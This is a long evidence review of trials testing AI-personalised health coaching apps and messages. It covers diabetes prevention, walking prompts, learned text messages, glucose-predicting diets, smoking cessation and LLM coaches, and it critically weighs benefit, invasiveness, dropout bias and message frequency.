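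An earlier trial, of a programme called Alive-PD, did include a group that received ordinary care. Alive-PD used algorithms to set weekly goals for diet, exercise and weight, and sent advice by email, web and phone. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* reports that HbA1c fell by 0.26 points over six months with the programme and by 0.18 without it. The difference was statistically significant but small. Because the trial compared the programme with ordinary care, it can't show whether personal goals worked better than standard ones would have.

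Sweetch's trial can't isolate the effect of personalisation either, but its participants were asked about the personalised part. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) analysed 151 people from the app group, 128 of whom answered a survey at the end of the year. Half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals. Only 37 said the same of the notifications, which are the AI's main function, and 39 disagreed. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from weighing and tracking, which an app can offer without reading users' calendars.

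People opened the app on a median of 98 days out of 330, and less often as the year went on. Those who used it most were more likely to succeed, but Lalani and colleagues caution that motivated people may both open an app more and lose more weight. Early success might also have encouraged people to keep opening it. Those who used it least had a median age of 52, compared with 65 for those who used it most. Use may have declined because people were irritated or bored, or because they had learned what they needed. The survey, which asked whether each feature had helped but not whether it had bothered anyone, couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

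According to the systematic review, 93% of people referred to the app started the programme and 64% completed it, compared with 83% and 50% in the group led by human coaches. This counts against the idea that patients find such apps intolerable, although people can easily keep an app on their phone and ignore it, whereas the human-led course required them to attend sessions.

The participants still found human coaching more acceptable than the app. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports on a follow-up study that gave them a 30-item acceptability questionnaire, on which the app's best score was below the human programme's worst. About 47% of the app group would have preferred a human coach, while 32% of the human-led group would have preferred the app. The app didn't try to hold a conversation, and people in the human-led groups could talk to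 each other, so the dissatisfaction may have more to do with a lack of company than with intrusion.

Adding a human coach to an app may also help users lose more weight. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research on HealthifyMe, a commercial weight-loss app, in which customers with both human and AI coaches lost over 74% more weight than those with only an AI coach, though the absolute difference was small. Customers who paid for a human coach may have been more determined to begin with.

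### Walking prompts and learned text messages

Sweetch's trial shows the effect of using an app for a year, so it can't isolate the effect of any single notification. The best source on single notifications is the first HeartSteps trial, which enrolled 44 adults before LLM coaches existed. The app randomly either sent a suggestion or sent nothing, and researchers compared how many steps people took in the next half hour.

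On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual 253, a 14% increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Suggestions added 167 steps (66%) at the start, but the effect then shrank. The researchers had listed this decline among their hypotheses when they registered the trial, according to Veeva's trial database. Suggestions to go for a walk increased steps by 24%, while suggestions to break up a spell of sitting had no clear effect.

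These gains are small for the number of interruptions. Five suggestions a day at 35 steps each add up to 175 steps, or about two minutes of walking. Some of those steps might only replace later ones, because a person who walks at 3 p.m. after a prompt may skip the walk they would have taken at 5 p.m. The trial also compared tailored suggestions with no suggestion, so a generic "go for a walk" might have worked just as well.

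Heart patients in a later trial showed a different pattern over time. HCPLive, a news site for doctors, reports that people in cardiac rehabilitation received tailored texts over 182 days, again at random moments. Among those with an Apple Watch, steps in the hour after a text were about 10% higher during the first month, though this was only a trend. The increase was 1% over the next three months and 6% over the last two. The late recovery is hard to explain and may be chance, since its confidence interval started at zero, but it is a reason not to assume that prompts always lose their effect permanently.

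DIAMANTE, which ran from 2020 to 2022, tested tailoring more directly. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to three groups for 24 weeks. A contextual bandit algorithm chose and timed daily texts for the adaptive group. The random group got texts picked at random from the same collection, such as "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal". The control group got only a weekly question about mood. Everyone had an app that counted their steps.

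According to the researchers' statistical model, daily steps rose by 19% in the adaptive group, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the control group. That sounds like a clear win for learned messages, but the adaptive group also started lower:

| Group | Modelled daily steps at start | Gain over 24 weeks | Implied steps at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
| Random | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
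| Control | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

By the end, the adaptive group, which received learned messages, was walking only about 50 steps a day more than the group that received random ones. Most of the adaptive group's greater improvement was catching up from a lower start. The messages may have caused this, but a group that happens to start low will often improve without help. The statistical model also allowed starting levels to differ between people but not trends within a group, which tends to make a difference in trends look more certain than it is.

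The adaptive group's extra steps could also have come from receiving more messages, however well the algorithm chose them. The system had the option of sending nothing, and the random group got no feedback text on 20% of occasions and no motivational text on 24%, compared with 6% and 9% for the adaptive group. The adaptive group therefore received about 18% more messages. An algorithm rewarded only for steps would be expected to send more texts, because there is no reward for sending nothing.

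The benefit was concentrated among patients from San Francisco's public clinics, where steps in the adaptive group rose by 31%. Among the 105 people recruited online, the adaptive group's trend did not differ significantly from the other groups'. Aguilera and colleagues suggest that clinic patients may have gained more because they rarely have access to such programmes, or because the team designed the messages with people like them.

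A larger trial from the same research group found no advantage for texts chosen by a learning algorithm. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) gave 1,121 adults 60 days of texts chosen by the algorithm, texts chosen at random, or mood questions alone. Symptoms of depression fell by about 25% across the groups, with no significant difference between them. Without the comparison groups, the team could easily have credited the algorithm with the whole improvement. The trial addressed mental health rather than lifestyle, but the method was similar.

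The best evidence for tailoring by a learning system comes from PEARL, the Google exercise trial in which fixed rules gave no significant advantage. It randomised 13,463 Fitbit users and analysed 7,711 of them. After a month, people whose nudges the learning system chose were walking 218 more steps a day than people who got random nudges. PEARL is a fairer test of tailoring than DIAMANTE because it is much larger. But 218 steps is only a couple of minutes' walk, and personalised messages can do worse than generic ones, as Ghose and colleagues found with a diabetes app.

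Tailoring can also mean asking less of people. Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, gave 64 people either a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day or a goal that software adjusted to them. Both groups had an app, so this was another reasonably clean test of personalisation, though a small one. After ten weeks both groups were walking less than before, but the group with personalised goals had declined less. Achievable goals may also annoy people less, but the outcome was step count, so this result doesn't show that.

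### LLM coaches

Unlike Sweetch, LLM coaches can hold a conversation. In the 2026 talk on the diabetes trial, Mathioudakis suggested that this might supply some of the trust and human connection that automated programmes lack. So far there is much less evidence on whether LLM coaches improve health.

Much of the research concerns the quality of the coaching. Huang, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human‑Generated Coaching Messages*, asked 87 adults in a weight-loss trial to rate messages from an LLM and from people. Ratings can show whether a message sounds helpful, but someone can rate a message highly without changing what they eat.

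Other developers have tried to automate motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the coach helps people find their own reasons to change. It is a sensible choice for an app that might otherwise nag. Galoustian (2025) explains in *Chatbots the New 'Doc?'* that counsellors already use it for habits such as smoking, but few clinics offer it because time, training and payment are limited. Shenoi and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM version in role-play and found that it stuck to the method about as well as a novice human coach. They call the comparison exploratory because the sample was small and only one person scored the conversations. Role-play also removes most of what could make a real conversation intrusive, since someone acting as a smoker has no habit to hide and can't feel judged in quite the same way.

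The small trial of HealthGuru, the sleep coach, came closer to measuring a health effect. It compared HealthGuru with a simpler chatbot, which was useful because both could hold a conversation. But the two differed in several ways, so the trial doesn't show that the bandit algorithm's choice of activity caused the extra 22 minutes of sleep. A convincing trial would follow several hundred patients for a year, compare an LLM coach with the same app without one, and measure weight or blood sugar instead of conversation quality.

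### Diets built on predicted blood sugar

Personalised nutrition has better evidence, partly because several teams have tested the same idea. Two people can eat the same meal and have quite different rises in blood sugar. Researchers in the Personalized Nutrition Project trained a model to predict this rise from clinical data and a person's gut bacteria. An app can then score meals for that person and recommend those that should cause a smaller rise.

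The most encouraging trial is *Personalized Postprandial Glucose Response–Targeting Diet Versus Mediterranean Diet for Glycemic Control* (Ben-Yacov and colleagues, 2021). The researchers randomly assigned 225 adults with prediabetes to a diet personalized by an algorithm or a Mediterranean diet for six months, then followed them for another six. About 200 completed the first six months. All participants wore a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor that measures sugar under the skin day and night, and logged their food on a phone.

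HbA1c fell by 0.16 points on the algorithm's diet and by 0.08 on the Mediterranean diet. Time spent with high blood sugar fell by 1.3 hours a day on the algorithm's diet and by 0.3 on the Mediterranean diet. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* reports that these differences lasted through the follow-up. The trial measured a real health outcome and used a good comparison diet, but the extra fall in HbA1c was small, at 0.08 points, the same as the difference between Alive-PD and ordinary care.

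The review argues that the benefit can't all be credited to the algorithm, because the programme also included glucose monitoring, feedback in the app and repeated contact with staff. Monitoring alone probably doesn't explain the result, since both groups wore the sensor. But people in the personalised group changed their eating more overall, and only their diet was designed to reduce blood sugar after meals. A standard diet with the same aim might have worked as well. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a diet that the algorithm had calculated for someone else.

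The Personal Diet Study in New York came closer to isolating the effect of the prediction. It enrolled 204 adults for six months, with an average age of 58, who had raised blood sugar and were overweight or obese (Healio, 2022). According to *Weight loss is associated with improved daytime time in range*, both groups got weight-loss counselling, a target of 500 fewer calories a day and the same app for logging meals. The app showed both groups their calories and nutrients. The personalised group also saw the predicted rise in their blood sugar, while the other group got advice to eat less fat.

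Weight loss was similar in the two groups. HbA1c and the number of blood sugar spikes were also no lower with the personalised diet, according to CSPI, an American consumer group that campaigns on food. This result is more worrying for personalised nutrition than a failed comparison with a human coach would be, because the prediction was almost the only difference between the groups, and it didn't help even with blood sugar, which it was supposed to improve.

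A trial in Sydney had a similar result. Khusainov's Russian-language report *Диета по алгоритму не превзошла обычное здоровое питание при старте метформина* (2026) describes the trial, which was published in November 2026. The researchers assigned 138 adults with prediabetes or early type 2 diabetes to either an algorithm's diet or a standard diet with less fat and more fibre. Everyone also started metformin, a common diabetes drug. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by about 0.3 points and weight by about 4.5 kg in both groups, and 14% of participants had dropped out. The trial gives no support for a large advantage from the algorithm's diet, but it could have missed a small one because the pandemic cut recruitment short and metformin lowers blood sugar by itself.

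Whether personalised diets work better matters for invasiveness because they require more from people than standard ones. Users must provide a stool sample so that the algorithm can identify their gut bacteria, and log their meals for months, including the ones they would rather not record. If a low-fat diet sheet works as well, most patients have little reason to do this. The trials' main results are about blood sugar and weight, so they can't show how many participants would agree.

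### Support for giving up smoking

Smoking trials have a clearer outcome than diet trials, because a person has either smoked or not. But some people say they have quit when they haven't, so careful researchers check, usually by measuring carbon monoxide in the breath.

Olano-Espinosa and colleagues tested whether a chatbot helps people stop smoking in a 2022 Spanish trial, which appears in the review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. They assigned 513 adult smokers at 34 primary care centres to either the chatbot (242) or usual care (271). After six months, breath tests confirmed that 26% of the chatbot group had stopped, against 19% of the usual-care group. The seven-point difference was on the edge of statistical significance. If the effect is real, it would be well worth having, because a chatbot could reach many smokers cheaply.

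Fewer than half of the participants completed the follow-up. Researchers usually count missing participants as still smoking, which is sensible for judging the treatment but doesn't explain why people dropped out. Some will have relapsed and felt embarrassed, others may have got tired of the chatbot, and a few may have quit smoking and seen no reason to come back. The trial also compared the chatbot with clinicians, so a fixed series of messages might have produced the same seven-point difference.

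A newer Dutch programme, Perfect Fit, combined help with smoking and exercise through a virtual coach on the phone. *Evaluation of the Feasibility and Acceptability of Perfect Fit* (2026) gives better evidence of what people thought than of whether they quit. On a scale from −3 to 3, 77 participants rated the coach −0.27 on average. They rated its usability highest and their relationship with it lowest. One participant liked the programme's setup but said, in effect, that the coach was the part they liked least.

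None of the 12 people the team interviewed felt uncomfortable or unsafe sharing personal information. Some said the questions weren't very sensitive, or that they trusted the study because of its link to Leiden University Medical Center. One person thought their data was being used "for a good cause". A smoker might well feel less comfortable if an insurer asked the same questions.

### Who is missing from the trials

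The Leiden interviews point to a general problem with using trials to judge invasiveness, which is that participants have agreed to take part. People who hate the idea of an app reading their location will usually ignore the invitation. Those who join and then dislike it are more likely to drop out, so they often miss the final questionnaire.

A made-up example shows how much enrolment and dropout can distort a trial's estimate of how many patients find an app invasive. Suppose a clinic invites 1,000 patients to try an app, and 300 of them would find it invasive. One in ten of those 300 joins, along with half of the other 700. Of the 380 participants, 30 (8%) find the app invasive. If half of those 30 leave before the final survey, along with a fifth of the other participants, the survey reaches 295 people, 15 of whom say the app is invasive. The researchers would report a figure of 5%, although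 30% of the patients invited would find the app invasive.

Real trials lose people at each of these stages. In the Sweetch trial, Lalani and colleagues analysed 151 people, 65% of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. Their median exercise before they started was 250 minutes a week, well above the target of 150. People who already exercise this much need little nagging from an app. Only 128 of the 183 people referred to the app (70%) completed the final survey, and Lalani and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect the views of those who had stopped using the app.

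Researchers sometimes remove more people before the analysis. The DIAMANTE team dropped 13 people who never installed the app or deleted it immediately, and another 14 whose step data was insufficient or wrong. These exclusions are reasonable for testing whether an algorithm can learn from steps, but they leave out people who deleted a tracking app immediately, who would be especially useful to ask about invasiveness. The 168 who remained had also been offered $110 for answering questionnaires, a payment that users of ordinary apps would not get.

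Later analyses can exclude more participants. The standard dataset from the first HeartSteps trial covers 37 people, and *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* uses 27 of them, after removing those who had never interacted with the app. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses ten participants from a year-long successor trial, chosen partly because each had less than 40% of their data missing. That criterion would probably exclude people who took off the wristband when they wanted to be left alone.

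Trials can also make an app seem more intrusive than it would be in ordinary life, because participants have to wear research monitors, give blood and fill in questionnaires as well. In the Sweetch trial, people wore an extra activity monitor for a week every month. Some participants may have blamed the app for the burden of the study. People who refuse an app might also get used to it if they tried it, so the number who turn down an invitation doesn't directly measure how many would dislike the app.

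A well-designed trial can measure an app's benefit more reliably than its invasiveness. Mathioudakis and colleagues divided the number of successes by everyone they had referred, including people who never opened the app. People the app drove away therefore counted as failures if they didn't lose weight. A satisfaction survey can't include dropouts in this way, because people who don't reply have no score. Researchers could measure invasiveness better by asking a single question about it in the first week, before most people have left, and by phoning those who delete the app to ask why.

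## Experiments on when personalised messages backfire

Trials of whole apps rarely show whether a particular kind of message helps people or annoys them, so some researchers have kept the app the same and varied the messages. In the most troubling of these experiments, patients with diabetes improved slightly less with personalised text messages than with no messages. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the headline figures suggest, but generic messages seem to have worked at least as well as personalised ones. In a newer experiment, people much preferred personalised messages, but those messages responded to something the user had just written.

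### Generic and personal texts for diabetes

Ghose, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Empowering Patients Using Smart Mobile Health Platforms*, report an experiment from 2015 and 2016 with the largest diabetes app in one Asian country. Users could log their blood sugar, meals, exercise and sleep, get a risk assessment and recommendations, put questions to doctors, and talk to other patients. The researchers randomly assigned 1,343 people, nearly all with type 2 diabetes, to five groups for three months:

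- no app
- a web version of the app, used on a PC
- the phone app alone
- the phone app plus generic texts about diabetes care, twice a week
- the phone app plus texts about the patient's own health, also twice a week.

The company's medical experts supplied the personal advice, so the experiment did not test messages written by AI. Both kinds of text contained only information that patients could already find in the app.

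Ghose and colleagues analysed the 1,070 people who stayed for the three months. They compared blood sugar before the experiment with blood sugar five months after the texts had stopped:

| Group | Patients analysed | Fall in blood sugar (mmol/L) | Fall in HbA1c (points) | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 156 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 38% |
| Web version | 209 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 31% |
| App alone | 230 | 0.63 | 1.03 | 9% |
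| App and generic texts | 234 | 0.68 | 1.16 | 13% |
| App and personal texts | 241 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 10% |

Blood sugar fell 18.2% more with generic texts than with personal ones, and 7.9% more than with the app alone. Together these figures give the effect of personal texts relative to no texts:

$$\frac{\text{fall with personal texts}}{\text{fall with the app alone}} = \frac{1.079}{1.182} \approx 0.91$$

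The app's effect was about 9% smaller with personal texts than without them, a difference of only 0.05 mmol/L on a scale where the healthy range is 3.9 to 7.1. The texts may have slightly reduced the app's benefit, but the average patient who got them still improved far more than the average patient without the app.

Even that small loss is doubtful. Ghose and colleagues report that the gap is statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. In groups of this size, a gap of 0.05 can be significant only if nearly everyone's blood sugar changed by the same amount, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 0.3 mmol/L or less. The readings patients uploaded had a standard deviation of about 2 mmol/L. The survey form was also imprecise, because it offered answers in bands 3 mmol/L wide, such as 6.1 to 9.1.

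The HbA1c results are odd too. A fall of 1.03 points would take the average patient who used only the app from 6.6% to about 5.6%, which is normal for someone without diabetes. A fall that large usually goes with a drop of about 1.6 mmol/L in average blood sugar, but these patients reported a drop of 0.63 mmol/L.

The comparison between personal texts and no texts also depends on the method of analysis. Ghose and colleagues used readings from the three months of the experiment to estimate how quickly blood sugar fell in each group. In four versions of this analysis, personal texts did worse than the app alone. In two others, which compared patients only with their own earlier readings, personal texts did better, by 12% and 28%. Generic texts did slightly better than personal ones in all six versions. Making the texts personal therefore probably brought no extra benefit for blood sugar, but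 it is unclear whether personal texts were worse than no texts.

### Effects on habits and contact with doctors

Exercise and sleep also improved least among app users who got personal texts. Ghose and colleagues estimate that, relative to web users, each doubling of time with the app increased daily exercise by about 6% for patients who got generic texts or none, and by 4.3% for those who got personal texts. For sleep, the increases were 18% with generic texts, 14% with none and 11% with personal ones. Calorie intake, however, fell by about 17% in all three groups.

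Some of the paper's wording makes these differences sound worse than they are. Ghose and colleagues describe a "15% decrease" in daily steps with personal texts compared with the app alone. But steps rose in both groups, by 2.7% with the texts and 3.1% with the app alone, and the 15% is the relative difference between those increases.

Patients who got personal texts also opened the app and logged their habits less often than other app users. This result best fits the idea that the texts put people off, but patients may have used the app less because they were already getting advice by text.

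Hospital visits and costs, however, fell most with personal texts. Visits over three months fell by 0.23 per patient with personal texts, compared with 0.14 with generic texts and 0.12 with the app alone. Spending on diabetes care fell by $31, compared with about $12 and $9. Ghose and colleagues suggest that personal messages built trust, so patients consulted doctors through the app instead of travelling to see them. Patients with personal texts averaged 4.35 such contacts over the three months, compared with 2.57 with generic texts and 1.44 with no texts.

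If those numbers are right, they fit poorly with the theory that patients resented the personal texts, because people don't usually contact a company three times as often when it is pestering them. But in their analysis of app use, Ghose and colleagues find that contact with medical experts rose least among the people who got personal texts, and they describe this as a lower frequency of contact. Both findings could be true if these patients wrote a lot early on and less later. Without a week-by-week count, it is hard to know how much weight to put on either.

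### Was intrusion to blame?

Ghose and colleagues think patients probably found the personal texts intrusive and controlling. They draw on self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which holds that people keep up a new habit better when they feel they chose it than when they feel pressured into it. The theory calls this feeling of choice autonomy, a narrower meaning than the word has in philosophy. A text that comments on a patient's dinner might make a walk the patient wanted to take feel like something done for the medical team.

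A related idea, reactance, is the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A teenager told to wear a coat may leave it at home on purpose. Reactance predicts defiance, such as skipping the walk or quitting the app, whereas self-determination theory mainly predicts that motivation will weaken. The diabetes experiment shows little sign of defiance. Patients who received personalised texts improved on average, and 10% of them dropped out, compared with 13% of those who received generic texts. A loss of motivation is more plausible, but during the experiment the researchers didn't measure motivation or ask patients whether they felt controlled.

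In September 2019, at least three years after the experiment ended, the researchers contacted 610 former participants from the three app groups and got 124 replies. Of those who replied, 58% were concerned about interruption and annoyance, 54% about unwelcome negative information and 53% about privacy. These figures are less informative than they look, because the researchers asked how people would feel "if we send you personalized guidance information", and some of those who replied may never have received a personal text.

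The researchers also interviewed seven people who had received the texts. Six complained that they were annoying, too frequent or a violation of privacy. One felt "like I am being watched by others". Another asked for texts that sounded less personal, more like an alarm clock than someone judging all the time. These two remarks describe experienced invasiveness very well, but each comes from only one person.

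Most of the interview complaints that Ghose and colleagues quote are about frequency. Frequency can't explain the result by itself, because the generic texts arrived just as often. But frequent messages could bother people more when they are personal, since a general tip about vegetables is easier to ignore than a remark about one's own blood sugar. To test this, researchers would have to vary frequency and content separately.

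Several other explanations fit the data about as well. Personal texts may have contained more bad news, because people with diabetes will often be told that their readings are too high. Ghose and colleagues propose comparing positive and negative personal messages. The generic texts may also have taught people more. They contained general knowledge about diabetes care, and in the 2019 survey 68% of respondents chose health knowledge as a favourite feature of the app, more than chose any other feature. The personal advice may also not have been very good. Given the problems with the figures, the difference could also be due to chance.

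A better experiment would keep the sender, length and topic of the text messages the same and vary only whether they mention the patient's own data. In vignette surveys, researchers can vary intrusiveness directly, but participants respond to imaginary apps, so these surveys can't measure effects on blood sugar.

### Messages that answer what the user wrote

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of producing a daily message about exercise, mostly with young adults at a university. Each day for 28 days, at a time they had chosen, participants answered questions about their mood, stress and confidence and wrote about their day. The system then picked one of the five methods at random and sent a message, which participants rated from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful).

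Every message used one of four techniques: asking people to track their activity, describing the benefits of exercise, warning of the harms of inactivity, or comparing them with others. Two of the five methods used fixed templates written by psychologists, with the technique chosen either at random or by a contextual bandit. The other three used an LLM, GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, to write a message based partly on what the participant had just written. In one of these, a bandit chose the technique, and in another, the prompt also included the participant's recent messages and ratings.

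In this experiment, the generic messages backfired. Participants preferred the LLM's messages, which averaged 3.8 to 3.9, to the templates, which averaged 2.6 to 2.8. In interviews with nine participants, the main complaint about the templates was that they did not respond to what people had written. One participant sometimes wrote a whole paragraph and was told to record how many minutes they had walked. Another said, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." Someone who mentioned the death of a close relative got a generic reply.

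Hofer's results may differ from those of the diabetes experiment because of who started the conversation. Hofer's participants had chosen what to reveal a few minutes earlier and expected an answer. The diabetes patients got comments on their health at times when they may not have been thinking about it. The same personal message can feel attentive in the first case and nosy in the second. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in participants, messages and outcome measures.

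It is also uncertain whether acknowledgement caused the higher ratings. Each technique had only one template, so participants saw the same few sentences repeatedly, while the LLM varied its wording. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, a more technical account of the same experiment, point out that the templates were also noticeably shorter. People may have taken length and detail as signs of effort. All three LLM methods used the participant's text, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of being acknowledged from the benefit of a longer, less repetitive message. An LLM message written without that text would have helped to distinguish the two.

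The choice of technique mattered less than the choice between templates and the LLM. Messages about benefits averaged 3.74 and warnings about inactivity 2.93. Part of that gap arose because people liked the LLM's messages whatever the technique, and the LLM chose benefits 60–70% of the time when it was free to choose. Song and colleagues' estimates, which adjust for this and other factors, imply a gap of about half a point. A typical warning began, "Skipping your 30-minute walk today increases your risk of weight gain", and people unsurprisingly found this less helpful than encouragement.

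### Why the bandit added nothing

Hofer and colleagues expected the combination of bandit and LLM to do best, but its messages had an average helpfulness rating of 3.79, the same as those from the LLM alone. Adding the bandit did not improve the ratings, even though it used Thompson sampling to learn from them and maximise them. Hofer and colleagues conclude that responding to the user may matter more than choosing the best technique.

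There is a simpler explanation in the mathematics. Song and colleagues give this formula for the rating that the bandit expects for technique $a$:

$$\text{expected rating} = X^\top \beta + \gamma_a$$

$X$ contains the user's answers that day, such as how confident they feel about exercising. $\beta$ is a set of weights for those answers, and $\gamma_a$ is the average effect of technique $a$. The first term is the same for all four techniques, so it doesn't affect which one the bandit chooses for a user. The bandit could therefore learn that people in general like messages about benefits, but not that one person likes comparisons, or likes them only on good days.

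One participant described this sort of variation. They were competitive and enjoyed comparisons, but such a message could be "either beneficial or detrimental" depending on their mood. A bandit with a separate set of weights for each technique might have learned this, though it would have needed more than a few hundred ratings. The bandit in this experiment never fitted the technique to the person, so the results give little reason to doubt that doing so can help.

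### Ratings, dropouts and openness

Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took an active part, 28 completed the final questionnaire and nine gave interviews. The 54 rated 941 messages, or about 17 each over 28 days. Hofer and colleagues argue that participants weren't just fans of the system, since they gave plenty of low ratings. That is fair, but as in the trials of whole apps, the ratings leave out people who never became active. Some of them may have been busy, as the study ran into final exams. Participants also got no money for completing only part of a stage, which would have kept in some people who might otherwise have stopped.

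The main outcome was a rating, so it is unknown whether the LLM's messages led to more exercise. Song and colleagues compared the answers of the 28 people who completed a motivation questionnaire both before and after the study. Afterwards, participants reported less guilt about not exercising but agreed more that exercise was a waste of time. Neither change was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of questions tested.

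The researchers didn't ask participants to rate intrusiveness either. The interviews suggest that at least some were comfortable disclosing a lot. They told the system about anxiety and overwork, and one shared things they wouldn't want to bother friends with, because it was "not an actual person". Another wanted it to remember more, to avoid repeating the same things every day. This fits with the diabetes patient who wanted texts to sound automated. Personal advice may be uncomfortable partly because patients imagine a person disapproving of them. If so, an AI coach has an advantage over the medical team that advised the diabetes patients.

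### Learning how the messages were made

Hofer and colleagues also tested whether knowing the method changed people's preferences. In the interviews, participants ranked ten of their own recent messages, two from each method. The researchers then explained how each message had come about and asked for a new ranking:

| Method | Average rating during the study (1–5, higher is better) | Average rank before explanation (1–10, lower is better) | Average rank after explanation |
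|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with recent history | 3.89 | 2.74 | 2.57 |
| LLM alone | 3.79 | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| LLM with bandit | 3.79 | 3.84 | 4.02 |
| Template chosen by bandit | 2.76 | 7.23 | 6.64 |
| Random template | 2.62 | 7.11 | 6.72 |

The LLM-only messages lost the most favour and the bandit's templates gained almost as much, although the wording hadn't changed. One participant trusted "the learning system" more than "just normal AI", assuming it had learned from more relevant data. Hofer and colleagues think people expected more from sophisticated methods than the messages delivered, and judged simpler methods more generously.

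That account doesn't fit the whole table. The LLM with access to people's history was arguably the most sophisticated method, and its average rank improved slightly. The changes are also small for a study of nine people, and no comparison group ranked the messages twice without an explanation. Asking people to reconsider also hints that their first answer might need changing. Every LLM method still ranked well above both kinds of template. This is mildly reassuring for an app company that wants to tell users when an LLM wrote their messages, because people who learned that an LLM had written their favourites still preferred them.

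### How often to send messages

The diabetes patients who complained about frequency were getting two texts a week, far fewer than the five prompts a day that HeartSteps could send. An experiment in Kenya suggests that their complaint may have been justified. *Mobile Phone Technologies Improve Adherence to Antiretroviral Treatment in a Resource-Limited Setting* (Pop-Eleches, Thirumurthy and colleagues, 2011) tested reminders with 431 adults who had recently started HIV treatment. Four groups got either short or long reminders, daily or weekly, and a fifth got none. Electronic caps on the medicine bottles recorded each opening, so the researchers didn't have to rely on patients' memories.

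Over 48 weeks, 53% of patients who received weekly reminders took at least 90% of their antiretroviral doses, compared with 40% of those who received none. Daily reminders made no detectable difference. A systematic review, *Interventions to improve antiretroviral therapy adherence among adolescents*, reports that neither short nor long weekly reminders were significantly better than no reminders when analysed separately (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The effect is significant only when the two groups are combined. Still, if reminders simply make up for forgetfulness, daily ones should have helped at least as much as weekly ones.

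The researchers' suggested explanation is that patients got used to the daily messages and began to ignore them, according to *Text Messages as Reminders for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in Kenya* by J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. Psychologists call this habituation. It differs from annoyance because someone who no longer notices a message isn't bothered by it. An app might get their attention back with fewer or more varied messages.

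The Kenyan trial gives little support to the idea that patients find personalised messages intrusive, though Ghose and colleagues cite it as evidence. It didn't test personal advice, and none of its reminders contained anything about the individual patient. The short one was "This is your reminder", and the long one added, "Be strong and courageous, we care about you." The researchers left out any mention of HIV because relatives might share the phone. The long reminders did no better than the short ones at getting patients to take 90% of their doses.

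More frequent messages don't always do worse. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage* reports a small exploratory trial of *Healthy Mind*, a stress management app, with 77 people. One group got occasional notifications, one got daily notifications, and a third got them at moments the app chose using sensor data. The daily and sensor groups, which received more notifications than the occasional group, also viewed and acted on more. They viewed about the same percentage and used the app about as much, so the extra messages don't seem to have driven them away. Choosing the moment with sensors worked no better than sending a notification once a day, so users of this app would have gained nothing by sharing data about their surroundings.

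The two trials measured different things, which may explain why their results conflict. The Kenyan trial counted opened medicine bottles, not opened messages, and a person can open a notification every day without changing their behaviour. Taking pills for a serious illness also differs from managing stress, so neither result shows how many messages would suit a diet or exercise app.

### Softer wording and real choices

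In *Identifying the Most Autonomy-Supportive Message Frame in Digital Health Communication*, Smit, Zeidler and colleagues (2019) tested whether politer wording makes health advice feel less pressuring. They studied 525 Dutch adults who used an online programme about eating more vegetables. Some got suggestions, such as "you could try to bring snack vegetables to work", and others got orders, such as "you must bring snack vegetables to work!" Self-determination theory predicts that people will feel more supported by the suggestions, and reactance theory predicts that some will resent the orders.

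The wording made no significant difference. People who got orders felt about as supported in making their own decisions as people who got suggestions, found the advice about as relevant and gave the programme similar marks out of ten. Smit and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier online programme about drinking, where a controlling tone caused no more reactance than a supportive one. People in that study rated both versions as supportive, so the difference in tone may have been too small to notice.

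*Information Safety Assurances Increase Intentions to Use COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications* describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which people who read a controlling message were more willing to download a contact-tracing app than those who read a supportive one. Downloading an app once in a pandemic differs from being told what to eat every day, and some people may have taken the firm wording as a sign of urgency.

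These null results don't show that pressure is harmless. Smit's team included only people who already wanted to eat 250 grams of vegetables a day, so the orders matched what they intended to do and posed little threat to their freedom. Smokers with no plans to quit would be a much tougher test. The programme also took only about 15 minutes, which is too short for repeated orders to become wearing.

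Wording may matter mainly to people who prefer a supportive style. Smit and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with printed newsletters, one about bowel cancer screening and the other about fruit and vegetables. In both, supportive newsletters changed these people's behaviour more than directive ones did. An app could find out which style users prefer with one question and no sensors.

Letting people choose worked slightly better than wording messages to suggest they had a choice. Smit's team let half of the participants decide which plans to make, such as how to get enough vegetables in a busy week. These participants rated the programme higher, and those with a strong need for autonomy also found the advice more relevant. The effect on how supported participants felt narrowly missed statistical significance. But people who could choose also got feedback tailored to their choices,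 while the others got one standard piece of advice for each kind of plan, so the higher ratings may reflect better tailoring as much as freedom to choose. The team didn't test whether participants ate more vegetables.

Letting users choose their own motivational approach can also narrow what they try. One of Hofer's participants predicted that such users would "only stick to like one type". Several participants said the random mixture had introduced them to techniques they wouldn't have looked for, and one said a constant approach would have been boring. They could enjoy the variety partly because each message came at an hour they had picked, after they had opened the app and written something.

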